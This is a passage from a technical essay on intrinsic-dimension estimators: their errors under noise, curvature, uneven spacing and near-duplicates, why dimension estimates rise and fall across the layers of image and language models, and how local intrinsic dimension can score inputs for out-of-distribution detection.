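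A few outliers distort the estimates much less than noise on every point does. When Binnie and colleagues turned 125 of the 2,500 points into outliers by multiplying their coordinates by random factors between 3 and 6, most estimators' results hardly changed. A distant outlier is rarely among the nearest neighbours of other points, whereas noise on every point disturbs every neighbourhood.

### Curvature and uneven density

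Curvature affects the estimate in two opposite ways. Straight-line distances take a short cut across a bend, which brings extra points into the larger balls and raises the estimate. But a surface that curves like a sphere also has less room at a given distance along it than a flat surface has, which lowers the estimate. For a sphere of dimension m and radius 1, the density of points at straight-line distance r is proportional to

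r^(m−1) · (1 − r²/4)^((m−2)/2).

A flat surface would give only r^(m−1). On an ordinary two-dimensional sphere, the other factor equals 1, so the two effects cancel exactly. On higher-dimensional spheres, the lack of room matters more, so the estimate is too low.

Binnie and colleagues compared two six-dimensional surfaces, the 6-sphere and SO(4), using 2,500 points on each and k from 4 to 50. SO(4) is the set of all rotations of four-dimensional space, with each rotation written here as a 4 by 4 matrix. At small k the Levina-Bickel estimates tended to be too high on both surfaces. As k grew, they ended up below 6 on the sphere but above 6 on SO(4), where the short cuts matter more. On the sphere, the 50th neighbour is at a distance of about 0.74. The formula gives a finite-distance LID of about 5.6 there, which roughly indicates the size of the error. Any correction that raised the sphere's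 estimate to 6 would make the SO(4) estimate worse.

Curvature causes little error when the dimension is low and points are plentiful. Binnie and colleagues estimated the dimension at the vertex of various two-dimensional paraboloids, sampled at a density that put 10,000 points on one of them. They tried 30 values of k between 20 and 165, and on average the Levina-Bickel estimate rounded to 2 for at least 27 of them.

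Uneven density can also push the estimate either way. A steady gradient has little effect, because a ball gains roughly as many points on one side as it loses on the other. At a peak, density falls in every direction, so enlarging the ball adds fewer points than it would if density were uniform, and the estimate is too low. In a sparse region between dense ones, the estimate is too high. One of the standard test surfaces has ten dimensions, uneven density and varying curvature. Binnie and colleagues never got the Levina-Bickel estimate above 7.3 on it, even with 5,000 points, but got 10.1 on a ten-dimensional cube. The test doesn't separate the effect of density from that of curvature.

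Another of their surfaces is curved and has 12 dimensions. The best setting gave exactly 12.0 with 625 points but 13.3 with 5,000, so the larger sample produced the less accurate estimate. Presumably two errors cancelled in the small sample, because having few points lowered an estimate that would otherwise have been too high.

### Ceilings set by the neighbourhood

Some estimators cannot return a high dimension from a small neighbourhood, whatever the data look like. Local PCA, for example, finds the directions in which a point's neighbours vary most and counts the ones with large variance. With k neighbours it can find at most k directions, so if the data have 50 dimensions and the user picks k = 20, the estimate cannot exceed 20. Binnie and colleagues recommend that software warn users when an estimate is close to this limit.

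Estimators that count neighbours without measuring distances have much lower ceilings. One compares the number of points reachable in one step between neighbours with the number reachable in two. Its estimate cannot exceed log₂(k + 1/(k + 1)), which is 4.3 at k = 20. Another, WODCap, uses the overlap between the neighbourhoods of two adjacent points. It needs about 130 neighbours to return a dimension of 20 and about 6.5 × 10^13 to return 200. Binnie and colleagues give figures four times as high because of an error in a power of two, but they are right that the number of neighbours needed grows exponentially with dimension.

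The Levina-Bickel estimator and TwoNN have no such ceiling, because their distance ratios can be arbitrarily close to 1. They can return a dimension greater than the number of axes. For them, k only has to balance noise at short range against the other errors at long range. The limit on local PCA matters most where points are scarce, as in the cloud of tokens from a short prompt.

### Even spacing and near-copies

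Estimators can also give wrong dimensions when points are spaced too regularly. Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026), in *IDEST*, placed up to 200 points at equal intervals along a noiseless helix, which has dimension 1. As they added points, the TwoNN estimate went to infinity, and the MLE did not settle at 1 either.

When points are evenly spaced, each has one neighbour on either side at almost the same distance, so the ratio of the second distance to the first is almost 1. TwoNN gives a very high dimension when these ratios are close to 1. The MLE uses the distances to the k nearest neighbours, which come in pairs (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and so on, in units of the spacing). With k = 20, these distances give an estimate of 1.20. The spacing doesn't affect this result, because the estimate depends only on ratios of distances. A larger k brings it closer to 1.

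Real data are rarely this regular, but a camera turning at constant speed or a set of images rendered on a grid of angles could come close. Mordacq and colleagues also point out that self-supervised training, in which a network learns from unlabelled data, makes the embeddings depend on one another. Some of these methods are designed to spread the embeddings out, so an embedding's nearest neighbours lie at more similar distances than they would if the points were independent, which raises the estimate.

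Near-copies have the opposite effect. Suppose the true dimension is 10 and k is 20. The 19 log ratios in the Levina-Bickel formula then add up to about 1.9. If one neighbour is a near-copy, a thousand times closer than the 20th neighbour, its log ratio alone is 6.9. The estimate falls from 10 to about 2.2, and an exact copy would reduce it to zero.

A small share of copies can also distort the estimate for a whole cloud. If 1% of the points in a 10-dimensional cloud have a copy a thousand times closer than their next neighbour, the maximum-likelihood version of TwoNN gives a dimension of about 6. The line fit is hardly affected because it discards the largest 10% of the ratios, which include those produced by the copies.

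### What the remedies can repair

Duplicate points are the easiest problem to fix, because the user can remove them before computing anything. The other errors are harder to fix, because the user can't tell from the distances alone which assumption has failed.

A common precaution is to repeat the estimate at many scales, by varying k or thinning out the data, and to look for a range where it stays level. This works when the noise is much smaller than the scale at which the surface bends. It would barely work on Adly's circle, where the neighbours would have to be much farther apart than 0.4 for the noise not to matter, but much closer than the radius of 1 for the circle to look straight. For a 1,000-dimensional ball, no scale would work, because even the nearest neighbours are almost as far away as everything else. Varying the sample size still helps there, because an estimate that keeps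 rising as points are added, as in the table above, has not converged, though noise can cause the same rise.

Some methods extrapolate such a trend to an infinite sample. One of them, IDEA, repeats the estimate on random subsets and fits a curve that levels off. The result depends heavily on the choice of curve. For the 70-dimensional cube, the three doublings of the sample size added 2.0, 1.8 and 1.6 to the estimate. The estimate levels off near 49 if each later gain is 0.2 smaller than the one before, but near 58 if each is 10% smaller.

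TwoNN fits a line to a plot that is straight only if the ratios follow the Pareto law, so the plot provides a built-in check. Near-copies bend its upper end, and evenly spaced points produce ratios that bunch together at m = 1. But a straight line can still have the wrong slope. In the 1,000-dimensional ball, the ratios for 5,000 points nearly follow a Pareto law with an exponent of about 210, so the fit would look good even though the estimated dimension would be too low by a factor of almost five.

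Calibration on synthetic data can remove the error completely if the synthetic data resemble the real data. The DANCo estimator, for example, compares the distances and angles in the data with those in samples of the same size from spheres of known dimension. With 5,000 points, Binnie and colleagues got 71 from it for the 70-dimensional cube, while the Levina-Bickel estimator gave 43 at best. But DANCo gave about 17 for the curved 12-dimensional surface and about 7 for the ten-dimensional one with uneven density. There is no way to tell which of these cases applies to a model's embeddings.

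Adly used calibration more modestly, and I think more convincingly, as a reason to reject estimates. Before the tests, Adly set a 50% limit on the average error. When the estimators exceeded it, Adly labelled all the dimension measurements unreliable and drew no conclusions from them. Such a test can show that an estimator fails at a given sample size and noise level, but an estimator that passes on spheres may still fail on embeddings.

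Replacing the estimator usually replaces one weakness with another. Mordacq and colleagues favour a method based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight links that connects all the points. For n points on a d-dimensional surface, its total length grows roughly as n^((d−1)/d). The user computes the length for subsets of different sizes, plots it against n on log-log axes, and converts the slope s into a dimension:

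d̂ = 1 / (1 − s).

On a curve, adding points soon stops making the tree longer, so the slope is 0 and the dimension is 1. Even spacing doesn't cause an error here, and the method gives the right dimension for the helix.

In high dimensions, the conversion from slope to dimension is very sensitive to small errors because the slope is close to 1. At d = 70 the correct slope is 0.986, and raising it by 0.005 changes the estimate to about 108. Like the other methods, this one needs many points. A closely related version estimated 41.6 for the 70-dimensional cube with 5,000 points. The method also produces one number for a whole point cloud, so it cannot score a single input against a reference set.

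Mordacq and colleagues describe the spanning-tree method as robust to noise, partly because small disturbances of the points change the tree only slightly. Binnie and colleagues, however, found that it tends to overestimate dimension when noise is present, and their result seems the better guide for embeddings. On Adly's noisy circle, the tree's links would stay nearly as long as the noise displacement however large the number of points, n. The tree's total length would therefore grow almost in proportion to n, and the estimate would be far above the circle's true dimension of 1.

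Local PCA needs a rule for deciding which variances count as large, and the choice of rule can determine the estimate. For the 20-dimensional Gaussian, with 5,000 points and k = 80, Binnie and colleagues tried eight rules at their default settings and got estimates from 1 to 20. They rate ESS more highly. This estimator uses the angles between neighbours and did well on flat high-dimensional data, even with few points. But none of the estimators they tested was satisfactory on curved or uneven data above six dimensions, and embeddings probably fall into that group.

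Binnie and colleagues advise using several estimators and a range of settings. This will reveal some problems, but agreement between estimators is reassuring only if they rely on different assumptions. On SO(4), the Levina-Bickel estimator and TLE approached the same value as k grew, but that value was too high. They also agreed on the 6-sphere, but on a value that was too low.

### Ranking with a biased estimate

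Estimates can be far too low and still rank datasets correctly. In the table, the 10-, 24- and 70-dimensional cubes have estimates of 10.1, 20.2 and 43.2 with 5,000 points each. The bias doesn't change the ranking here because the cubes differ only in dimension, with the same sample size and shape and no noise.

Estimators can rank dimensions in the wrong order when the shapes differ. With 1,250 points and the same setting for both, Binnie and colleagues report a Levina-Bickel estimate of 15.4 for the curved 12-dimensional surface and 14.8 for a 17-dimensional cube. The standard deviations were about 0.2, so the reversal is not just chance. Noise can cause more extreme reversals, such as a noisy circle getting a higher estimate than a clean 10-dimensional cube. Nearest-neighbour estimates are therefore not always lower bounds on the true dimension, though people often describe them that way.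 They could safely be read as lower bounds if scarce data were the only problem, but the estimates for the noisy circle and SO(4) exceed the true dimension.

Schulte and Rügamer make a similar objection to comparing the layers of one network. They prove that the true dimension cannot rise across layers, even though the estimates rise.

A ranking by estimated dimension can also be useful even if it doesn't match the ranking by true dimension. Mordacq and colleagues computed their spanning-tree estimate on the embeddings of 33 pre-trained image models and compared it with the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on each model's embeddings. Models with lower estimates tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about −0.8 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). This is good evidence that the estimate helps in choosing between models, but it doesn't show that models with lower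 estimates have lower true dimensions.

An alarm can work without a correct ranking if the estimate stays steady on normal inputs and changes on abnormal ones. The reference and new estimates must use the same number of points. The estimate for the 20-dimensional Gaussian was 16.5 with 625 points and 18.6 with 5,000, with standard deviations of only 0.3 and 0.1. An alarm that compared 625 new inputs with a reference estimate from 5,000 would therefore report a drop of about two dimensions even if nothing had changed. Drawing random sets of 625 from the reference inputs and estimating the dimension of each would remove this error and show how much the estimate varies on normal data.

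## Why dimension estimates change inside deep networks

A network gives each input a new embedding at every layer, and dimension estimates from two layers can differ by a factor of ten on the same inputs. A detector therefore needs a baseline for the layer it uses. Retraining the model or rescaling its embeddings also changes the estimates.

### The rise and fall across layers

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) measured how the estimate changes across the layers of 14 trained image classifiers. They applied TwoNN separately to each of seven large ImageNet categories, using 500 photographs per category. In the VGG and ResNet families, the estimate rose to between 100 and 120 about a third of the way through the network, then fell to around 10 at the output. In the last hidden layer, about 2,000 images from all categories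 gave estimates between 12 and 25. Networks with lower estimates in that layer made fewer errors on new images, with a correlation of 0.94 between dimension and error.

The hump in the estimates across layers comes from training. Ansuini and colleagues found that the estimates stayed low and nearly flat in a VGG-16 network with random weights. They also trained a small network on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and the estimate grew through the second half of that network.

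Language models show a similar rise and fall in dimension across their layers. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per embedding. They took 20-token passages from three text collections and used the Gride estimator to measure the dimension of the last token's embeddings at each layer. The estimates were on the order of 10. In four models the high-dimensional phase began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. An untrained model had no peak, and shuffled text gave a much lower one, although shuffling can raise the estimate when it is computed over the tokens within a single prompt.

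Cheng and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the embeddings. Around the peak, the classifiers became good at detecting swapped words and out-of-place nouns, but worse at recovering the length of the passage. They concluded that the peak marks where the model first fully analyzes grammar and meaning. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, found the hump across 28 models answering multiple-choice questions. In most of them, the peak roughly coincided with the layer where a confident answer first appeared.

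### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer accept these measurements but deny that the early rise is a rise in dimension. Their argument starts from a property of the functions that layers compute. A function f is Lipschitz if some constant L satisfies

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

for all x and y, so it can stretch distances by a factor of at most L. Linear and convolutional layers, the usual activation functions, pooling, residual additions and normalisation layers are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them.

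Now take a small ball of radius ρ around an input x. The layer sends everything in it to within Lρ of y = f(x). The ball of radius Lρ around y therefore holds at least as much probability as the original ball did:

ν(B(y, Lρ)) ≥ μ(B(x, ρ)),

where μ is the distribution before the layer and ν the distribution after it. Take logs of both sides and divide by log(Lρ). This is negative for small ρ, so the inequality flips:

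log ν(B(y, Lρ)) / log(Lρ) ≤ log μ(B(x, ρ)) / (log ρ + log L).

As ρ goes to zero, log ρ goes to minus infinity and the constant log L becomes negligible. The left side becomes the pointwise dimension after the layer and the right side becomes the pointwise dimension before it, so the layer cannot raise the dimension. The same argument applies to each layer in turn, so the whole network cannot raise it either. For example, a network can fold or flatten a two-dimensional sheet but cannot make it three-dimensional.

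Separate surfaces for separate classes don't explain the rise in the estimates, because the argument applies at each point. Schulte and Rügamer checked this on a ResNet-34 and found that the estimates rose even within single classes.

Two common operations are not Lipschitz over all inputs. Self-attention, by which tokens exchange information, has no single L that works for every input. Top-k gating, which routes a token to a few of a model's subnetworks, makes abrupt jumps. Schulte and Rügamer restrict the theorem to sets of inputs on which each layer is Lipschitz. The theorem still seems to apply to networks with either operation. Pointwise dimension depends only on tiny balls around each point, so a suitable L only has to exist near each point. Self-attention meets this condition because it is smooth. Gating divides the inputs into finitely many regions, and the layer can still be Lipschitz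 inside each one.

There is a more serious gap for transformers, the architecture behind language models and many vision models. The theorem concerns the complete state of a layer, meaning the embeddings of all tokens together, but studies of transformers usually record one token, which keeps receiving information from the others. In a standard vision transformer, the class token that summarises the image starts out identical for every image. Its cloud is then a single point with dimension zero, and must gain dimension in later layers to describe the image. The cloud's dimension can rise from one layer to the next, but it can never exceed that of the input images. The contradiction is therefore solid for the image classifiers that Ansuini and colleagues studied, where the estimates used the full output of a layer, and weaker for single-token clouds.

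### How an estimate can rise when the dimension doesn't

A layer can raise the estimated dimension without raising the true dimension. For example, 1,000 points scattered at random on a strip 10,000 units long and 1 unit wide are typically several units from their neighbours along the strip. The width hardly affects these distances, so TwoNN gives a dimension of about 1. If a layer shrinks the length to 1 unit and leaves the width unchanged, the points fill a square and the estimate rises to about 2. This layer is Lipschitz with L = 1, so the theorem applies, and the true dimension is 2 both before and after the layer.

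*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives much the same explanation for rises in estimated dimension near the input. With a finite set of points, multiplying one coordinate by a large enough factor makes a many-dimensional surface measure as one-dimensional.

Ansuini and colleagues produced this effect deliberately by adding a random amount of brightness to each image of a handwritten digit, the same for every pixel in that image. This stretched the data along one direction, and the estimate at the input fell from about 13 to about 3. In a small network trained on the altered images, the estimate rose and then fell across the layers, which it had not done with the original images. Overall brightness does not indicate which digit is in the picture, so the early layers presumably learn to suppress it, and the estimate reflects the finer variation again. Real photographs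 also vary strongly in brightness and contrast, so the estimate may rise in the early layers of image networks partly because it was too low at the input.

### Text has dimension zero

For language models, Schulte and Rügamer prove the stronger result that the pointwise dimension is zero at every layer, which also closes the single-token gap for text. A vocabulary is finite, so there are finitely many prompts of any given length, and the set of all possible prompts is countable. A deterministic model maps each prompt to one point per layer. If a prompt has probability c > 0, every ball of radius r around its embedding has probability at least c. The pointwise dimension is therefore at most the limit of log c / log r as r goes to 0, which is zero because c is fixed.

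A dimension of zero is correct, but it can't help detect unfamiliar inputs because every text collection has dimension zero. It also can't be observed in practice. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different 20-token prompts, and no sample could come close to showing that they are isolated points. The measured values near 10 describe how 10,000 prompts spread out at much larger distances.

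A stored photograph also has finitely many possible pixel values, so the same reasoning might seem to give images dimension zero. Schulte and Rügamer reply that digital storage only approximates light, which varies continuously. One picture can change smoothly into another, whereas no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". Sets of 8-bit image files and sets of prompts are both finite, so this is a judgement about which idealisation is useful, but it seems reasonable. The face photographs from the opening example vary with two continuous angles, and calling them zero-dimensional would discard that useful information.

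### Growing distances and spreading variance

After ruling out true dimension as the explanation, Schulte and Rügamer looked for a property that does change across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The embedding vectors have 4,096 entries at every layer, so the number of entries cannot cause the estimates to change. The average cosine similarity between prompts also hardly changes with depth in any of the three models.

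The distances between neighbours grow with depth. In the early layers, the distances to the first and second neighbours grow by about the same amount as those to the 32nd and 64th, so the ratios move towards one and the estimate rises. In later layers, the farther neighbours move away slightly faster, and the estimate falls a little. The norms of the embeddings (their distances from the origin) grow along with the neighbour distances. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the model moves prompts into different parts of the space as it adds context to each one.

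The estimate rises because close neighbours separate proportionally more than distant ones. Growing norms cannot fully explain the rise, because a uniform change of scale does not change the estimate. In convolutional image networks, the norms tend to shrink with depth, yet the estimates still rise in the early layers.

In language models, dimension estimates can rise across layers because context separates prompts that start together. Before the first layer, the last token's embedding contains nothing about the preceding words, so passages of equal length that end in "the" all start at the same point. Later layers add context and move them apart. Suppose that at some layer a prompt's two nearest neighbours lie at distances 1 and 1.1, and that the next layer adds context in new directions, separating each pair by a further √3 at right angles to the old difference. By Pythagoras, the distances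 become 2 and about 2.05. The dimension estimate, log 2 / log m, where m is the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller, rises from about 7 to about 27. A Lipschitz layer can add this much separation only to prompts that are already some distance apart, so the effect does not raise pointwise dimension, which depends only on points arbitrarily close together.

Schulte and Rügamer also found that the estimates follow the entropy of the eigenvalue spectrum. To compute this, centre the embeddings on their mean and find the variance along each principal direction. Let pᵢ be the share of the total variance in direction i. The entropy is

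S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The entropy S is high when many directions share the variance and low when a few directions dominate. With 100 equal directions, S is log 100, or 4.6. If one direction takes 90% of the variance and the other 99 share the rest, S falls to about 0.78, the value for about 2.2 equal directions. In the three language models, the entropy rose in the early layers and fell in later ones, closely matching the dimension estimates. The same was true of the vision transformers and convolutional networks tested. Unlike the norm, the entropy does not change when every vector doubles in length, which makes it a better candidate explanation.

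Older results from Ansuini and colleagues limit this explanation. They generated Gaussian points with the same covariance as the last hidden layer of VGG-16. Covariance determines the spectrum, so the real embeddings and the Gaussian points have the same spectral entropy, apart from sampling error. TwoNN estimated a dimension of about 18 for the real embeddings. Its estimate for the Gaussian points was far higher and kept growing with the sample size. The estimator evidently responds to curved or clustered structure that isn't reflected in the spectrum.

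They also counted how many principal components were needed to reach 90% of the variance at each layer. This count had a similar profile in trained and untrained VGG-16, whereas TwoNN's profiles were very different. The count and the entropy are different summaries of the spectrum, but the result suggests checking whether entropy and dimension still move together in untrained networks, which Schulte and Rügamer did not report. For now, the match between entropy and dimension across layers is good evidence that spreading variance contributes to the hump, and weaker evidence that the two measure the same thing.

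The entropy is still worth computing for a batch alarm. It needs no neighbour search or choice of k, so if it reacts to the same shifts as the dimension estimate, it is probably the better score.

### Zero radius and finite distance

The theorem concerns balls whose radius shrinks to zero, but an out-of-distribution detector uses the distances to perhaps 20 stored neighbours, which are some way from the input. The detector also compares new inputs with reference inputs at the same layer, rather than comparing one layer with the next, and the theorem allows the estimate to differ between those two sets of inputs.

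Ansuini and colleagues made this reply before the objection was raised, writing in 2019 that the dimension of real data always depends on the scale of the analysis. A referee went further in NeurIPS's published reviews of their paper, *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*. The referee argued that real objects vary in endlessly many ways, so their true dimension is presumably infinite, and one can measure only an effective dimension that depends on noise, sample size and scale.

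An effective dimension is easier to defend if it stays about the same over a range of scales. Cheng and colleagues varied the neighbour rank k, comparing the distance to the k-th neighbour with the distance to the 2k-th. The estimates usually levelled off around k = 32, and halving or doubling k changed them only slightly. This supports the choice of k, but it tests only a narrow range of distances. Values of k from 16 to 64 use neighbours from the 16th to the 128th, and in a 10-dimensional cloud the 128th is only 8^(1/10), or about 1.23, times as far away as the 16th. In a cloud of higher dimension, the range would be even narrower.

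The reply does support using dimension estimates to flag unusual inputs. If ordinary inputs reliably give an estimate near 12 at some layer and a batch of damaged images gives 20, the difference is real and worth investigating, whatever the true dimensions are. The reply also leaves most of Cheng and colleagues' findings intact, because their evidence for a change of function in the middle layers came largely from classifiers and comparisons between models.

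If the estimate is treated only as a summary of distance ratios, it loses its usual meaning. A rise from 12 to 20 then means that neighbour distances have become more alike, not that the inputs vary in eight more directions. Added noise could cause this, as could the loss of one dominant direction, as on the strip. The estimate also depends on the choice of coordinates. True dimension stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, but rescaling one axis can change a finite-distance estimate. The estimate is therefore preferable to other summaries, such as spectral entropy or plain k-NN distance, only if it detects out-of-distribution inputs better.

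Schulte and Rügamer propose a minimum test for future estimators: their values should not increase across the layers of a Lipschitz network. This makes sense for a method meant to recover the true dimension, at least when it uses the full state of each layer. But the test is a poor guide to choosing an out-of-distribution detector, because an estimator that always returned 5 would pass.

### Fine-tuning

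A finite-distance estimate can also shift when the inputs are ordinary. Fine-tuning, or further training on narrower data, is a common cause. In *Less is More*, Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on 10,000 examples from a collection of customer-service dialogues. They pooled 60,000 token embeddings from thousands of passages and applied TwoNN to the 128 nearest neighbours of each token.

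After fine-tuning, the estimates fell by 1.19 standard deviations on dialogues held out from training, but moved by only about 0.1 on Wikipedia text and Reddit comments. Even on the dialogues, the two models' estimates overlap a lot. If both sets of estimates were normally distributed with equal spread, a random token in the original model would have a higher estimate than a random token in the fine-tuned model about 80% of the time.

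Ruppik and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning lowers the dimension on the fine-tuning data and barely changes it on other text. But in one of their experiments, fine-tuning GPT-2-medium on Wikipedia lowered the estimates on Wikipedia and raised them on the dialogues and the Reddit comments. A detector that still uses a baseline from before fine-tuning could therefore flag ordinary Wikipedia text because its estimates are too low, and ordinary dialogues and Reddit comments because theirs are too high.

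In an emotion classifier built on BERT, the mean dimension estimate fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 after one pass through the training data, then gradually rose to about 8 as the model began to overfit. Anyone who updates a monitored model therefore has to recompute the baseline by running the reference inputs through the new version. Replacing the model with another also requires a new baseline, and Ruppik and colleagues warn against comparing absolute values between architectures.

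Fine-tuning might also help detection. If it lowers the dimension estimates for inputs from the intended task and leaves other estimates unchanged, it could widen the gap between normal and out-of-distribution inputs. The experiments with RoBERTa are consistent with this, but they compare two models on the same text, whereas a detector has to separate two kinds of text within one model.

### Layers and normalisation

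Dimension estimates depend on where within a layer the embedding is read, as well as on which layer it comes from. A transformer layer computes an update and adds it to a running total, the residual stream. Joshi and colleagues measured both the output of the layer's feed-forward part and the stream after the addition. Estimates from the feed-forward output had clear peaks and steep falls, while those from the stream changed more gradually. A study that reports a sharp peak at layer 15 is therefore a poor guide to designing a monitor that reads the residual stream.

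How a study represents a passage also matters. Cheng and colleagues used the last token and placed the processing of meaning at the first peak. An earlier study by Valeriani and colleagues averaged over all tokens and placed it in the valley after that peak. Cheng and colleagues think the different choice of embedding may explain part of the disagreement.

The last layer needs particular care because many language models apply an extra normalisation step there. Schulte and Rügamer found that this step makes embeddings much longer in Llama and Mistral and much shorter in Pythia, so they left the last layer out of most of their plots. If a software update switched from returning embeddings after the final normalisation to returning them before it, the effect could look just like a change in the inputs.

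Multiplying every embedding by the same number does not change the dimension estimate, but other kinds of rescaling can. Scaling each embedding to length 1, as users of CLIP normally do before comparing images with captions, removes all variation in length, so embeddings that differ only in length become identical. Many normalisation layers give each coordinate its own multiplier, which can stretch or shrink the cloud of embeddings along particular axes and so raise or lower the estimate, as it did on the strip.

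Estimates also depend on what the normal data contains. Cheng and colleagues got lower estimates on a collection of novels than on Wikipedia or a broad mix of web text, code and papers in all five language models they tested. They suggest that the novels, which were in lower case, were the least like the models' training data. But the novels may vary less than the other collections, so the lower estimates may not be a sign of unfamiliarity.

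### Images and text in one cloud

CLIP places images and captions in a shared space, but the image embeddings occupy one region and the text embeddings another. Researchers call this separation the modality gap. Even an image and its own caption usually sit on opposite sides of it. The gap can change a dimension estimate in two ways, depending on how the user builds the point cloud.

If the user pools images and captions, nearly every input's nearest neighbours are of its own type, and the pooled estimate falls between the estimates for the two types. Suppose TwoNN gives 20 for the images alone and 10 for the captions alone. Its maximum-likelihood form combines these as a weighted harmonic mean, so an even mix gives about 13.3. If captions grow to 80% of the traffic, the estimate falls to about 11.1, even though the individual images and captions are no more unusual than before.

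The effect is stronger when the user scores a caption against a reference set of images, because the gap then adds a similar amount to every distance. For example, if two image embeddings would lie 0.5 and 0.6 from the caption without the gap, and the gap adds 0.8 at right angles, the distances become about 0.94 and 1.00. The ratio between them falls from 1.2 to 1.06, which roughly triples an estimate based on that ratio. A normal caption would therefore look highly abnormal simply because it is text.

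The gap also affects spectral entropy much more than it affects neighbour-based dimension estimates. For example, images and captions might each spread their variance evenly over the same 100 directions, with the gap between the two groups lying along a 101st. If the gap accounts for half of the total variance in an even mix, the entropy falls from that of 100 equal directions to that of 20. The neighbour-based estimate hardly changes, because neighbours almost never lie across the gap. Keeping a separate reference set for each type of input avoids all of these effects.

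## Scoring an input against a reference set under natural distribution shift

A natural distribution shift is one that nobody engineered to fool the model, such as an unfamiliar object in the road or a new kind of customer query. To detect such inputs one at a time, a designer runs some thousands of normal inputs through the model and stores their embeddings as the reference set. For each new input, the detector then

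1. computes the embedding at the same layer, normalised in the same way,
2. finds its k nearest neighbours in the reference set,
3. computes the Levina-Bickel estimate of LID from the k distances, and
4. compares the result with the scores of normal inputs held out of the reference set.

The last step needs held-out inputs because a stored input would be its own nearest neighbour, which would reduce its estimate to zero. The held-out scores also show how much the estimate varies across ordinary inputs. If 8 of 1,000 held-out inputs score higher than the new input, it is more extreme than the other 99.2%, and the threshold determines whether it triggers an alarm.

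The neighbour search used to estimate LID also gives the k-NN distance with almost no extra computation, so the main test of LID is whether it detects inputs that the distance alone misses.

### What moving an input does to its score

If an input's five nearest references lie at distances 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the LID estimate is about 4.2, using k − 1 in the formula. If the input then moves a distance of 2 at right angles to the region that holds these references, each squared distance increases by 4, by Pythagoras. The distances become about 2.15, 2.19, 2.24, 2.28 and 2.33, and the estimate rises to about 19.5.

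The estimate rises because the farthest of the five references is now only 8% farther away than the nearest, down from 50%. The reference set is unchanged, and the data vary in no more directions than before.

For a general displacement h, let r₁ to r_k be the distances before the move. When h is large, the log ratio for neighbour j is about (r_k² − r_j²)/(2h²), so

LID ≈ 2h² / (average of r_k² − r_j²).

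For a fixed set of neighbours, the LID estimate and the k-NN distance both rise steadily with h, so they rank two inputs displaced from the same spot in the same order. LID can add information only through its denominator, which is larger where the references are more widely spaced, so in effect it measures displacement relative to the local spacing.

The next table compares the group of references above with a looser group in which every distance is ten times as large.

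| Input | Mean distance to 5 references | LID |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, tight group | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| Displaced by 2, tight group | 2.2 | 19.5 |
| Ordinary, loose group | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Displaced by 2, loose group | 10.2 | 4.3 |

Any distance threshold low enough to flag the displaced input in the tight group would also flag every ordinary input in the loose group. LID avoids this mistake. It barely changes when an input in the loose group is displaced by 2, which seems right because 2 is small compared with the spacing there. LID loses this advantage if a model's normal embeddings are about equally spaced everywhere.

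### Unfamiliar inputs with ordinary scores

An unfamiliar input goes undetected if the model places it among the references. For example, an image network that has learned to sort fruit mainly by colour and shape may put an unknown orange fruit in the middle of the oranges. Its distances to its neighbours are then ordinary, so any score computed from them is ordinary too.

LID has a further weakness when the normal data have different dimensions in different regions. Suppose the embeddings of scanned invoices vary in 3 directions and those of street photographs in 20. Held-out scores will then run from about 3 to well over 20. An unfamiliar document displaced from the invoices might score 12, which is four times the usual score for invoices but within the normal range for the reference set as a whole.

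Rare but valid inputs cause the opposite error. If the reference set contains nothing like an input, its nearest references might lie at distances 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 4.4, which gives an LID of about 17. Adding one similar example at distance 0.5 lowers the estimate to about 1.7, while the mean distance falls only from 4.2 to 3.4. A larger k reduces the effect, but LID remains far more sensitive than the mean distance to a single nearby reference. The same drop would occur if an unfamiliar input landed near one stray reference.

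### Using dimension to interpret a distance

Instead of treating LID itself as the alarm, a detector can use it to decide how surprising a distance is. Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, take this approach. They cite a 2018 paper by Houle, Schubert and Zimek as evidence that outliers tend to have high LID, but their own score, DAO, doesn't use the LID of the input being judged. It uses the LID of that input's neighbours:

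DAO(q) = (1/k) · Σ [T_k(q) / T_k(o)]^LID(o),

where the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o of the input q, and T_k is the distance from a point to its own k-th neighbour. Because volume grows as distance to the power of the dimension, each term estimates how much denser the data are around the neighbour than around the input. If the input's k-th neighbour is 20% farther away than is usual nearby, the score is 1.44 in two dimensions but about 38 in twenty. An older method, SLOF, uses the same formula with every exponent set to 1.

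Anderberg and colleagues tested DAO on 480 synthetic datasets. Each contained two clusters of 800 points in a space with 32 axes, one cluster with dimension 8 and the other with a dimension between 2 and 32. They labelled the most extreme 5% or so of each cluster as outliers. When both clusters had dimension 8, DAO, SLOF, a related method called LOF and the k-NN distance performed equally well. The k-NN distance's AUC fell behind DAO's by almost 0.01 for each dimension of difference between the clusters. For clusters of dimension 8 and 32, the gap would be more than 0.2.

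The k-NN distance fails here because points in higher-dimensional clusters are farther apart. Two random points from a standard Gaussian are typically about 4 apart in 8 dimensions and 8 apart in 32. Ordinary points in a higher-dimensional cluster can therefore be farther from their neighbours than outliers in a lower-dimensional one. The synthetic tests can't show how DAO compares with the Mahalanobis distance, because Anderberg and colleagues defined the outliers by their Mahalanobis distance within each cluster.

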